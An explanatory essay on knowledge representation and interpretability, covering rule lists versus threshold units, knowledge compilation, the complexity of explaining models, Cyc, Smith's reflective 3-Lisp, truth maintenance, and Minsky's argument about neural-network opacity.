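Suppose a doctor diagnoses a disease whenever a patient has at least 10 of 20 symptoms. A single threshold unit can represent this with 20 weights, all equal to 1, and a threshold of 9.5. A plain list of if-then rules needs 184,756 rules, one for each way of choosing 10 symptoms out of 20.

The list can't be shortened if each rule can only test a combination of symptoms and conclude that the patient has the disease. Some rule has to apply to a patient with exactly 10 symptoms, and it must require all 10. If it left one out, it would also apply to someone with only the other nine. So every set of 10 needs its own rule. With a threshold of 20 out of 40 symptoms, the list would have about 138 billion rules, while the unit would need only 20 more weights.

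Some other readable formats avoid this problem with flat lists. A *decision diagram* is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which different paths can lead to the same question. For this disease, it can go through the symptoms in order and track only how many are present and how many are absent. It can stop at the tenth symptom present or the eleventh absent, so the whole diagram needs only 110 questions. Rules could do the same with intermediate conclusions such as "seven of the first twelve symptoms are present". If the weights were all different, however, the diagram might have to track many more possible totals.

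Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compared more than a dozen formats for propositional logic in this way. *Knowledge compilation* means translating a body of knowledge into a format that makes later questions quick to answer. The translation may be slow, but a program only has to do it once. For each format, Darwiche and Marquis worked out how compact it can be and which questions have a fast method, meaning one whose time grows no faster than a fixed power of the structure's size. The table below gives some of their results, along with the size of each format in the symptom example:

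| Format | Size for "at least 10 of 20" | Does this simple conclusion follow? | How many cases fit? | Are two stores equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of requirements, each an "or" | 167,960 requirements | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| List of combinations, each an "and" | 184,756 combinations | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Restricted and/or circuit | Roughly as small as the diagram | Fast | Fast | No fast method known |
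| Decision diagram with a fixed order | 110 questions | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| List of every case | 616,666 cases | Fast | Fast | Fast |

"Slow" here means that no method is fast in every case, assuming, as is usual, that P ≠ NP. Each requirement in the list is a statement such as "at least one of these 11 symptoms is present". Ordinary if-then rules are requirements too, since "if *x* is a canary, then *x* is a bird" means that *x* either is not a canary or is a bird. Simple rules like this one are much easier to reason with than the general form in the table.

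The restricted circuit is a compromise in which the parts joined by an "and" never share a condition, and the parts joined by an "or" can never be true together. A program can then count the cases in which the circuit is true by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or", with a small adjustment if some parts mention fewer conditions than others. These circuits are never much larger than decision diagrams and can be far smaller, but nobody knows a fast, exact method for checking whether two of them are equivalent.

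A format that answers questions quickly may still be hard to change. Darwiche and Marquis found no format suitable for compilation in which a program can always combine any number of structures quickly with "and". Adding many new facts may therefore mean compiling everything again. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) describes a format that classifies a case by finding the most similar stored example. It answers several kinds of question quickly but has no fast general method for updating the structure after learning that one condition is true. The paper concludes that this makes the format a poor choice for compilation.

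A format can also be easy for a program to use but hard for people. Darwiche and Marquis note that the most powerful formats they studied are unsuitable for people to write or read directly.

### The cost of an explanation

A program can justify a classification by finding the features that determined it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard this is for different kinds of model. It defines a *sufficient reason* as a set of features that guarantees the model's output, whatever the other features are.

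The toy unit for flying birds had weights of 0.7 for "bird" and −0.3 for "ostrich", and a threshold of 0.5. For an ostrich, being an ostrich is a sufficient reason for the output "does not fly", because the total is then at most 0.4. For a canary, being a bird is not a sufficient reason for "flies", because the total would be only 0.4 if the bird were an ostrich. The smallest sufficient reason is that the canary is a bird and not an ostrich, which is the explanation a person would want.

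To find such a reason in any linear model, a program can rank the features by how strongly each supports the output, take the top few, and check whether they guarantee the output even if all the others count against it. This doesn't work in a multilayer network, where the effect of one feature can depend on the others.

Barceló and colleagues also considered the smallest change to the input that would reverse the output, and the number of possible inputs that would get a positive answer if some features were fixed. Their results for all three kinds of model are:

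| Task | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count the positive cases | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means "fast" in the sense used above. The other labels are classes of problems for which no fast method is known, and computer scientists generally believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. In a multilayer network, even checking a proposed reason is hard, let alone finding the smallest one.

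Multilayer networks never do better than decision trees or linear models, but neither of those is always best. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, often considered the most readable models. However, the path from the top of a tree to its answer is already a sufficient reason, and it may be short enough. Exact counting is hard for linear models, but they allow a fast, close approximation, which multilayer networks do not. Depth also matters. Under further technical assumptions, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for some networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with 6.

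These comparisons measure time relative to the size of the model. If a decision diagram has to be billions of times larger than a network that computes the same function, a fast method for the diagram may still take longer than a slow one for the network.

Another way to explain a network is to look for a *circuit*, a small part of it that produces some behaviour on its own. Trying every part is impractical, since even 100 units have about 10³⁰ subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many versions of this problem are intractable for multilayer networks, and that many of these remain so even if an approximate answer is acceptable. But some less ambitious searches can be done quickly, so the difficulty depends a great deal on what researchers want to learn from the circuit.

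These are all worst-case results. Barceló and colleagues show that a multilayer network can imitate any logical circuit, so some networks are equivalent to logic puzzles. If the usual assumptions are right, no method can explain all such networks quickly. But the results don't show whether training on photographs or sentences produces them, and a trained network might have enough regular structure to be much easier to explain. A useful explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest possible one.

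They do rule out a fast method guaranteed to find the best explanation for every network. The same limit applies to a researcher's software and to another part of the system examining the network's weights. A method that works well on many networks might therefore fail on the next, unless someone can show that trained networks have a property that makes them easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for such properties, and stress that fast computation is only a stand-in for what people mean by interpretability. A program can easily analyse a linear model with a million weights, but nobody could understand the model by reading it.

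### Building knowledge by hand

The best-known attempt to write down common sense is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its entries cover things people rarely bother to say, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Later estimates put Cyc at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, but it still fell well short of ordinary common sense.

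Such projects grow partly because, as Minsky noted, rules need more exceptions as a field broadens. Cyc also faced the trade-off between expressiveness and speed. Its developers kept a very expressive language, but general-purpose logical reasoning was too slow, so they wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules for common kinds of question. This was much closer to what Doyle and Patil recommended than to restricting the language.

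Training a large language model can cost as much as building Cyc did, but nobody has to decide which facts to include or how to phrase them. However, nobody can open the trained model and read what it has learned. In Cyc, an expert can find a false statement about canaries and change it, although no one could read all 30 million statements to find out which are false.

### Does legibility cost accuracy?

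In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a simple model can often do about as well as a complicated one when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or medical history. She disputed the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate, and said that people making important decisions should use one instead of trying to explain an opaque model afterwards.

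One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can take more than a hundred factors into account, but a learned list of three rules had similar accuracy on data from Florida. The list predicted another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. COMPAS therefore gained little from its complexity. But neither method was right much more than two thirds of the time, and it isn't surprising that a simple model matches a complex one where no method predicts very well.

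In the 1990s, researchers found that neural networks were better than logistic regression, a simple linear method, at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma patients really had died less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed.

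*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Doctors could also see the curve for asthma and remove its effect. In this case, doctors needed to be able to read the model to use it safely, and making it readable did not appear to reduce its accuracy.

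Rudin argues that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In the three-weight network, for example, one of the many sets of weights that fit both birds looked just like a rule with an exception. But finding the simple model can still take a lot of computation and expert work.

Legible models often seem to be as accurate as neural networks on tables of meaningful features, but not on photographs, speech and ordinary text. A single pixel means very little, and nobody has a short list of rules that recognises canaries in photographs as well as a neural network does. Some image classifiers compare parts of a picture with typical examples, sometimes with little loss of accuracy, but they still use a neural network to measure similarity. For general conversation, no legible model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

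### The formats compared

| | Rules | Semantic networks and frames | Relational databases | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Usually written by hand, though programs can learn short lists | Usually built by hand | People or programs enter each fact | Automatic, from large numbers of examples |
| Exceptions | Need priorities or extra conditions | Easy, unless a concept inherits conflicting properties | The query has to check for them | Learned from examples, but may affect other answers |
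| Inversion | Possible, with a search | Easy if the program can follow links both ways | Easy | Often unreliable for facts learned in one direction |
| Correction | Easy to change a rule, harder to foresee the effects | Easy | Easy if each fact is stored once | Hard to change one fact along with its consequences and nothing else |
| Justification | The rules used | The path followed | The rows used | No ready-made record, and the best explanation can be very hard to find |
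| Size | Small for simple rules, but flat lists can become enormous | Small for inherited properties, awkward for combinations of conditions | Grows with the number of facts | Compact for combining many pieces of evidence |

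## What a system needs in order to reason about its own knowledge

Readable formats mostly help people. A physician can read the rules behind a diagnosis and judge whether they are good reasons, but MYCIN only printed them. To justify, correct and survey its own beliefs, a system has to do some of that reading itself. In his dissertation, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) tried to work out what this would require.

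Smith began with the two-part test described earlier, which he called the *knowledge representation hypothesis*. It holds that an intelligent machine contains readable statements of what it knows, and that these statements help to cause its behaviour. Another process inside the machine works on the statements according to their form alone. For example, a Lisp interpreter turns (+ 2 3) into 5 without using the fact that "2" stands for a number. Smith saw no reason to believe that everything with knowledge must work this way, and he doubted that even one such machine could be built. He investigated the hypothesis because most researchers in the field took it for granted.

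They also tended to assume what Smith named the *reflection hypothesis*. If a machine can reason about canaries by manipulating representations of canaries, then it should be able to reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own structures and operations. But a machine doesn't automatically have representations of itself. Smith compared expecting a process to see the structures it is made of with expecting a camera to photograph its own shutter. An interpreter can apply "If *x* is a bird, then *x* flies" thousands of times even though nothing in the system represents the fact that the rule exists.

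### A description that makes a difference

Suppose someone adds a tenth sentence to the nine facts: "Assume that a bird flies unless something shows that it doesn't." The sentence describes how to reason about birds, but an interpreter that treats every rule as strict won't reason that way. It will still derive that ostriches both fly and do not fly. Smith discusses a similar default for a program that repairs electronic circuits, which should assume that the power supply works unless it has been told otherwise. Writing this default down in logic gives the program a theory of a different kind of reasoner, but the program itself still reasons in the ordinary way.

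The system still needs a *causal connection* between the description and the thing described. *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984) explains that this connection has to work in both directions. Someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to think about it needs to know what they were doing when the boat went over, and a general account of how they paddle won't help much. For the thinking to be useful, their conclusions must then change how they paddle. *Reflection*, in this sense, is a system's reasoning about its own knowledge and processes using a description that stays accurate as they change and can also change them.

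### How a 3-Lisp program repairs itself

Smith built a programming language, 3-Lisp, to show that a computer could do this. In Lisp, a program is a piece of data, so one program can easily read or rewrite the text of another. But the text doesn't show what the program is doing at a given moment, so 3-Lisp provides two more structures that do. The *environment* pairs the names a program is using with their current values. The *continuation* records what remains to be done with the result of the current step. For example, while a computer is adding 2 and 3 to work out (2 + 3) × 4, the continuation is to multiply the result by 4. Ordinary Lisp interpreters depend on this information too, but they don't normally make it available to the program they are running.

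A 3-Lisp program accesses these structures by calling a *reflective procedure*. The interpreter runs this procedure as if it were part of the interpreter, one level above the program that called it, and gives it the program's current environment and continuation. The procedure can inspect them, change them and let the program continue. It can also discard the continuation, which stops the program. A programmer can define a "quit" command this way in a few words.

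In Smith's example, someone gives an empty list to a small program that returns the sum and average of a list of numbers.

1. The program adds up the list and gets 0.
2. The routine for averages finds that the list is empty, so it would have to divide by zero. It calls a reflective procedure named DEBUG.
3. DEBUG receives the environment and the continuation and prints a warning. The user looks up SEQ, the routine's name for its list, and finds that it is empty.
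4. The user changes the value of SEQ to the list −5, 0, 20.
5. The average of this list is 15/3 = 5. DEBUG hands the 5 to the continuation, and the original program resumes and returns 0 and 5.

A person chose the new numbers here, but used ordinary 3-Lisp expressions to enter them, and a program could contain the same expressions.

Smith points out that the answer is wrong, because the average belongs to the new list and the sum to the old one. The environment held the current value of SEQ but did not record that the 0 had been computed from an earlier value. Smith advises running the whole computation again or writing procedures that examine the continuation more closely. So even a complete and accurate description of the present state may leave out something a system needs when it revises an earlier conclusion.

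The example also shows that a system needs a suitable place from which to examine itself. In Smith's first version of DEBUG, the user's commands ran one level above the faulty program. Using SEQ there caused an error because the name existed only on the level below, and it took several awkward attempts to get around this. Smith then redefined DEBUG so that the commands ran in the program's own environment.

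### An infinite tower

A reflective procedure is a program, and it may need to reflect on what it is doing. Smith therefore defined 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, all written in 3-Lisp. The first runs the user's program, the second runs the first, and so on.

An ordinary computer can handle the tower because almost every level just runs the standard interpreter on the level below. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) shows how. The computer first runs the program as if none of the user's code had to run at the level of the first interpreter or above. If some of it does, the computer restarts the program with one more interpreter in between, and repeats this as often as necessary. The method works for any program that reflects to a finite depth, but every extra interpreter can make the program many times slower. Des Rivières preferred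 an implementation that moves up a level in the middle of a computation and comes back down when nothing unusual is happening above. The version of 3-Lisp that Smith described in 1984 ran the whole tower with about 50 lines of code.

3-Lisp still hides much of its own working, including how it detects errors and reclaims memory. It also depends on a particular theory of Lisp, and a language designer who explained Lisp without environments would give the program something else to inspect. More seriously for anyone interested in knowledge, 3-Lisp has no way to express a statement. A program can set *x* to 3 or test whether *x* is 3, but as Smith notes, it cannot assert that *x* is 3. It can describe its own computation but has no beliefs to describe. Smith therefore called 3-Lisp *procedurally* reflective and regarded full reflection as a much larger task.

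### An agent with the file of its own weights

A system can fail to reflect because it can't access where its knowledge is stored, because it has access but no description in terms it can reason with, or because it has a good description that isn't connected to its behaviour.

Lisp programmers were familiar with the last of these, because they had long written interpreters for Lisp in Lisp itself. Such an interpreter is a very clear account of how Lisp works, and a program can read it. But it describes Lisp in general, so the program can't use it to look up the variables of the interpreter that is running the program. *Procedural Reflection*, part of the documentation for 3-Lisp, points out that a "quit" command inside the described interpreter does not stop the real one.

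A language model can have the opposite problem. Suppose a model with 8 billion weights works as an agent that can run programs and open files, including a file of its own weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 16 gigabytes. The agent can print any number in it, compute averages and compare one part with another. Someone then asks the agent to use the file to find out whether it believes that ostriches fly.

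The file probably labels each block of numbers with its place in the network, such as the output matrix of the MLP in layer 17. These labels describe the network well enough for a program to rebuild and run it, but none of them is about ostriches or flying. Even in the network with three weights, the number −1/3 meant little without the other two, and in a large model the relevant combinations may involve millions of numbers. So even with full access to the file, the agent can't read any belief directly from it.

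Debuggers read something that looks similar, the computer's internal records of which procedures are in progress. Smith calls these records descriptions of the process in a "rather inelegant language", and notes that they are always available and always true, because the computer uses them to run the program. Both points apply to weights too. But the debugger's designers know which entry holds the value of SEQ, whereas nobody designed the code in which a network stores its facts.

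The agent can also change its behaviour by overwriting the file, once somebody reloads it, so in that sense the connection is there. But without a usable description, the agent can't work out which numbers to change to believe something else about ostriches. It could get part of a description by running a locate-and-edit method on itself, but it would then run into the same problems with these methods that human researchers do.

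Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, describe Smith's subject as programs that know about their own text and the context in which they run. A neural network's weights are at best the text. The context is in the activations, which exist only while the model is running, so even a perfect English translation of the weight file would leave it out. An agent using that translation to work out why it had just given a particular answer would have only a general account of how it works, like the canoeist who can describe only how they paddle in general.

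### A program that read MYCIN's rules

3-Lisp reflected on a computation, but other researchers had already built systems that did something similar with knowledge. Smith mentions two as clear examples of the reflection hypothesis. One was TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis wrote at Stanford in the 1970s so that physicians could correct MYCIN without going through a programmer.

If a physician disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS went back through the rules that had led to it and those that had failed to apply. At each step the physician could say whether a rule was wrong or something was missing, and could then type a new rule in restricted English. Before adding the rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with a *rule model*, a summary it had computed from the existing rules on the same subject. For example, if most rules that used the site of a culture to classify an organism also mentioned how the organism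 had entered the body, but the new rule didn't, TEIRESIAS pointed this out and offered to add a condition.

Davis also let experts write *metarules*, which are rules about other rules. An expert could use one to recommend that, for a certain kind of abscess, MYCIN try the rules that mention one family of bacteria before those that mention another. A metarule describes MYCIN's own rules and changes the order in which MYCIN uses them, so it has the causal connection that the tenth sentence about birds lacked.

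The description was quite shallow, though, because a rule model recorded which conditions tended to occur together but contained no medical knowledge to explain why. TEIRESIAS would therefore flag a correct but unusual new rule, and it could not detect a mistake shared by all the existing rules.

### Keeping the reasons for each belief

The other system was Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979. It records the reasons for each belief and uses them to decide which beliefs the system should currently hold. Despite its name, it doesn't check whether those beliefs are true. A belief is *in* if it has at least one valid reason and *out* if it has none. A reason can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out, and the second kind of requirement makes defaults possible.

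Here is what happens to some beliefs about Pip the canary when somebody withdraws "birds fly":

| Belief | Recorded reason | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | Entered by a person | In | Out |
| Canaries are birds | Entered by a person | In | In |
| Pip is a canary | Entered by a person | In | In |
| Pip is a bird | "Pip is a canary" and "canaries are birds" are in | In | In |
| Pip flies | "Pip is a bird" and "birds fly" are in, and "Pip does not fly" is out | In | Out |
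| Pip's cage needs a lid | "Pip flies" is in | In | Out |

The system follows the recorded reasons forward from the withdrawn belief. "Pip flies" has lost its only valid reason, so it goes out, and so does the belief about the cage. "Pip is a bird" stays in because it never depended on "birds fly". If somebody had also entered that they saw Pip fly, "Pip flies" would have a second reason and would stay in. The system keeps the old reasons, so if "birds fly" comes back in, it can restore the other two beliefs without deriving them again.

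The same mechanism handles Olga the ostrich. The system's reason for believing "Olga flies" also requires "Olga does not fly" to be out. When the system learns that she is an ostrich, "Olga does not fly" comes in and "Olga flies" goes out.

Suppose the system believes that Pip has healthy wings because Pip flies, and also has a rule that anything with healthy wings flies. When the system stops believing that birds fly, "Pip flies" and "Pip has healthy wings" could still support each other. Doyle's system therefore has to make sure that the chain of reasons for each belief ends in something that doesn't depend on that belief.

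With a record like this, the program in Smith's example would have withdrawn its sum of 0 when the value of SEQ changed. A forward-chaining rule system could likewise withdraw "Sam flies" on learning that salmon are not birds. But a truth maintenance system treats each belief as a label and doesn't check whether a reason is a good one. If another program records "salmon are fish" as the reason for "Pip flies", the system will keep "Pip flies" for as long as it holds "salmon are fish".

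### What MYCIN's rules left out

In 1983 William Clancey reported what happened when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The students could read the rules, but the rules lacked much of what the students needed to know.

One of MYCIN's rules, for example, was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth permanently. MYCIN could follow the rule without the reason, but a doctor needs it to see that a child with a life-threatening infection and no other treatment might be better off treated with tetracycline, even if it stains their teeth.

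The order of conditions in some rules also reflected an unstated strategy. A rule about meningitis checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so that MYCIN wouldn't ask the physician whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule didn't record this purpose, and a reader might well think that being over 17 was medically connected with the disease. The order of checks in the earlier ostrich routine left an exception unstated in the same way.

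TEIRESIAS could read every one of these rules, but like the students, it could not have found the reasons behind them, because the people who wrote the rules had left those reasons out. Clancey later built a version of the system, NEOMYCIN, in which separate rules expressed the strategy.

Readable rules are therefore not enough for reflection. MYCIN's rules were easy to read, but they didn't include the reason tetracycline is bad for children. A neural network has a different problem, because it may well contain a good deal about that reason, but in weights that nobody can easily read.

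### Retraining, self-simulation and self-report

Some other processes can look like reflection from outside. Retraining, for instance, changes what a network knows without using any description of what it knew before. The step that taught the small network that canaries don't fly used only an input, an output and a target. A harder case is an agent that keeps notes on its mistakes, turns them into training examples and trains on them. This is reflection, since the agent is reasoning about its own errors and its notes lead to a change in its weights. But the notes are only loosely connected to the stored knowledge. They describe the agent's behaviour rather than what is stored, and the training might also disturb facts about ostriches that they never mentioned.

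An agent with its own weight file could also load a second copy of itself and ask the copy whether ostriches fly. The copy's answer should predict its own very well, apart from the randomness in how models pick tokens. But anyone else with the file could do the same, and the answer comes without a reason or any indication of what to change if it is wrong. Smith points out that any general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any other, including itself, without the simulation affecting the machine that runs it. Self-simulation would be more useful to an agent considering a change to itself. It could edit the copy first, ask it about ostriches, salmon and a few thousand other things, and adopt the edit only if the answers were acceptable.

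A plausible report is the easiest of these to mistake for reflection. Smith gives the example of a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that what he says, which may all be true, applies to him. Similarly, a language model asked why it believes ostriches don't fly can reply that they have heavy bodies and small wings. This is a good reason, but many books about birds give it, so the model could produce the same explanation whatever had led to its belief.

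One way to test whether a system's description of its beliefs is connected to those beliefs is to alter each and check the effect. Changing a stored belief or the reasons for it should change the system's report, and changing the description should change its behaviour. Doyle's system meets both conditions. Withdrawing "birds fly" removes the explanation of why Pip flies, and deleting the recorded reason removes the belief. An experimenter can try the first test on a language model by altering its activations and asking it to report any change. The second test is harder to define because the model has no separate description of its beliefs to edit.

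## Minsky's argument that neural networks block reflection

An agent that opens the file of its own weights can read every number in it without finding a single belief. In 1990 Minsky called this sort of opacity the most serious limitation of neural networks, and in *The Emotion Machine* Minsky blamed it for the failure of a whole line of research. He never set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but the two texts together give these steps:

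1. To reason about a body of knowledge, a process needs pieces that stand for the parts of that knowledge and the relations between them.
2. In a trained network, no single number stands for such a part.
3. Processes outside the network cannot recover the parts at a bearable cost.
4. So other processes cannot reason about what the network knows.
5. Past a certain complexity, learning requires such reasoning.
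6. So a system that learns only in this uniform, distributed way will eventually stall.

The conclusion about reflection comes at step 4. The last two steps add a forecast about learning, and someone could accept the first four and reject the forecast.

### Opaque to whom?

People call computer systems opaque for quite different reasons. A company may keep its program secret, or a user may lack the training to read it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets both cases aside and considers what a skilled person with full access might still not understand. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

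| Transparency | What a person with it knows | How a system can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which rules turn inputs into outputs | Programmers have patched a climate model so often that nobody can state the algorithm it follows |
| Structural | How the code carries out those rules | A ready-made routine accepts the data but performs a different calculation from the one the programmer expects |
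| Run | What happened on one occasion, with that hardware and those data | Cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a telescope carried by a balloon |

A patient person could trace a photograph through a small deep network, unit by unit, and predict how the network will classify it. Creel points out that this person might still not know why the network gets the answer right or how much each unit contributed. The network would then lack functional transparency, even though all of its arithmetic is visible.

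Minsky's argument mostly concerns functional opacity, but to another process in the same mind rather than to a person. Creel quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who in 2009 defined opacity relative to an agent, so that a process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the relevant elements of it. She also quotes Jenna Burrell, who wrote in 2016 that machine learning is opaque because optimisation over a huge number of variables doesn't match the way people reason. The other process in Minsky's argument might be far faster than a person, so a network could be opaque to people but not to that process.

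Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with it. Minsky's version is best understood as a relation between two systems, because whether one is opaque to the other depends on which concepts the other already has.

Reflection also requires some run transparency, because a system needs access to what it was just doing, but Minsky's argument is about the stored facts.

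### Rough models of a network

The first step is plausible. To recognise that "ostriches do not fly" is an exception to "birds fly", a process needs separate representations of ostriches, birds and flying, and a way to represent how they are related. Minsky illustrated this with two ways to store the concept of an apple. In a semantic network, different links record where to find an apple and what to do with it, and another process can follow them. In a network of weights, the links differ only in strength. He concluded that a machine with only the weights might recognise an apple but couldn't reason about it.

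However, Minsky weakened this step by conceding that the pieces don't have to be in the network. One part of a mind can watch what another part does and build its own model of it, and he suspected that the parts of human brains mostly learn about each other this way, "like miniature scientists". For example, a process could show a network 200 animals and record its outputs. If the network outputs "flies" for every bird except ostriches, penguins and kiwis, the process can write down a rule with three exceptions and reason about it.

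Such a model may be wrong about the inside of the network. Minsky thought this didn't matter as long as the model was useful often enough. He even preferred a rough model to an exact one, because it could use concepts the observer already had instead of only repeating the network.

Doctors can use a program that works this way. Creel describes LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 to explain the outputs of other programs. To explain a diagnosis, LIME varies the patient's record slightly, measures how the diagnosis changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula shows the doctor which symptoms counted for the diagnosis and which counted against it, but it is reliable only for patients much like this one.

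How accurate such a model can be depends on the network. The earlier network with three weights only adds up its inputs, so an observer can find all three weights in three queries by turning on one input at a time. In a network where the effect of one input depends on the others, every combination could in principle have its own output. Forty yes-or-no inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and after trying a million of them, an observer would still have to guess the outputs for the rest.

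A rough model also helps more with some of the five requests than with others. To list the things that fly, the observer can look through its own notes. To justify an answer, it can offer a rule such as "the network outputs 'flies' for anything with wings", which may predict the outputs well without describing how the network computes them. Correction is the hardest request because finding that the network outputs "flies" for salmon doesn't show the observer which weights to change. It can only train the network on the right answer and check which other answers have changed.

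So step 4 is too strong. Other processes can reason about what a network knows, but only by building a model from its behaviour, unless they can also find the parts inside it.

### Five plus seven

Minsky illustrates the second step with the number 12. Someone who sees only the 12 can't tell whether it came from 5 + 7, 9 + 3 or 27 − 15, or whether it is the number of eggs in a nest or a grandchild's age. A weight has the same fault because it records only the combined effect of many examples. Similarly, MYCIN's certainty factor of 0.8 didn't show the rules behind it.

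This is true of a single number, but a set of numbers can contain parts that cannot be seen in any one of them. Smolensky argued in 1988 that what other theories treat as one symbol usually corresponds in a network to a large number of "subsymbols", the activities of individual units. An analyst therefore has to combine many units to find the symbol. Smolensky admitted that this makes such networks quite difficult to analyse.

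Smolensky also worked out a way for units to hold a structure whose parts another process can recover exactly. He called it a *tensor product*. Take the sentence "The ostrich chased the canary". It has two roles, the chaser and the chased, and each role has a filler. Give each of them a short list of numbers:

- ostrich = (3, 1)
- canary = (1, 2)
- chaser = (1, 1)
- chased = (1, −1)

Adding the two birds gives (4, 3), but "The canary chased the ostrich" gives (4, 3) as well. To keep the sentences apart, the network has to *bind* each bird to its role. It does this by multiplying each number for the bird by each number for the role. The ostrich's 3 turns the chaser's (1, 1) into (3, 3), and its 1 leaves (1, 1) as it is. The network then adds the results for the two birds:

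| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich as chaser | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Canary as chased | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Sum | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The four numbers in the last line can be the activations of four units. To find out who did the chasing, another process multiplies each row by the chaser's numbers, adds the products and divides by 2 (which is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1):

(4 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 2 = 3

(3 × 1 − 1 × 1) / 2 = 1

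The answer is (3, 1), the ostrich. Using the numbers for the chased role instead gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), the canary. The reversed sentence has the activations 4, −2, 3 and 1, and the same steps return the birds with their roles swapped.

The method gives an exact answer because the two roles are perpendicular (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0), so the canary's contribution cancels out when the chaser is retrieved. If the roles weren't perpendicular, the answer would include some of the canary. The method also needs many units. Fillers with 100 components and roles with 10 need 1,000 units, and a sentence inside another sentence needs 10,000.

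The 4 in the top row is 3 + 1, which nobody could tell from the 4 alone. But a reader who has the numbers for the roles can work out both birds from the four activations together. The same arithmetic works for weights. The locate-and-edit methods described earlier install a new fact by adding a product of this kind to a weight matrix.

### Do the parts do any work?

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published a well-known criticism of neural networks in 1988. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and argued that this is because thoughts have parts, much as sentences have words. The word "Mary" is physically present in the written sentence, so a process can respond to it. They argued that a neural network either lacks such parts and leaves this ability unexplained, or has them and is just another way to build a symbolic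 system.

Smolensky offered tensor products as a reply. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't actually present in the network. While the network represents the chase, its units have the activations 4, 2, 3 and −1, and no unit has the ostrich's 3. They argued that only activations that exist can cause anything, so the ostrich's numbers can't explain what the network does next. Somebody could just as well describe the 4 as 2 + 2. Smolensky accepted that the individual activations cause the network's behaviour but held that the parts still explain it.

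An experiment can partly settle this for a particular network. Suppose the network has another unit, whose output is half the sum of the activations in the top row. With the ostrich as chaser, the output is 3. It stays 3 if we replace the canary with any other animal, but changes if we replace the ostrich. By the usual test for causes, the chaser's identity affects this unit and the chased animal's doesn't. If the network has no such unit, the ostrich's numbers may exist only in an analyst's description.

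That is enough to answer Minsky, whose argument depends only on whether another process can get at the parts. It doesn't fully answer Fodor and McLaughlin, who also wanted to know why every mind that can represent one of the two sentences can represent the other. Tensor products don't fully explain this, because neural networks don't have to use them.

Minsky could make a similar objection. Smolensky's construction proves that a network can hold recoverable parts, but not that ordinary training produces them. Some of Kim and colleagues' family networks developed reusable matrices for relations and others did not, which suggests that training sometimes produces such parts.

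### The cost of recovering the parts

The process could recover the two birds only because it had the numbers for the roles. Without those numbers, the same activations can be read in other ways. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two fillers would be (4, 3) and (2, −1), and the four activations are equally consistent with both readings. An outside process therefore has to work out the roles, either by comparing the activations for many sentences or by finding out which combinations the later layers use.

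Minsky gave little evidence that this must require too many resources. His main reason for calling the problem intractable was that human brains seem to have evolved very little ability to solve it, despite the immense time since the first simple nervous systems. Brains may be a poor guide to computers here. A program can copy every weight in a network, run the same input a million times and change one activation at a time to see what happens, while one part of a brain can't list the strengths of the connections in another part. The worst-case results on explaining networks don't settle the matter either, because they don't show how hard it is to explain the networks people actually train.

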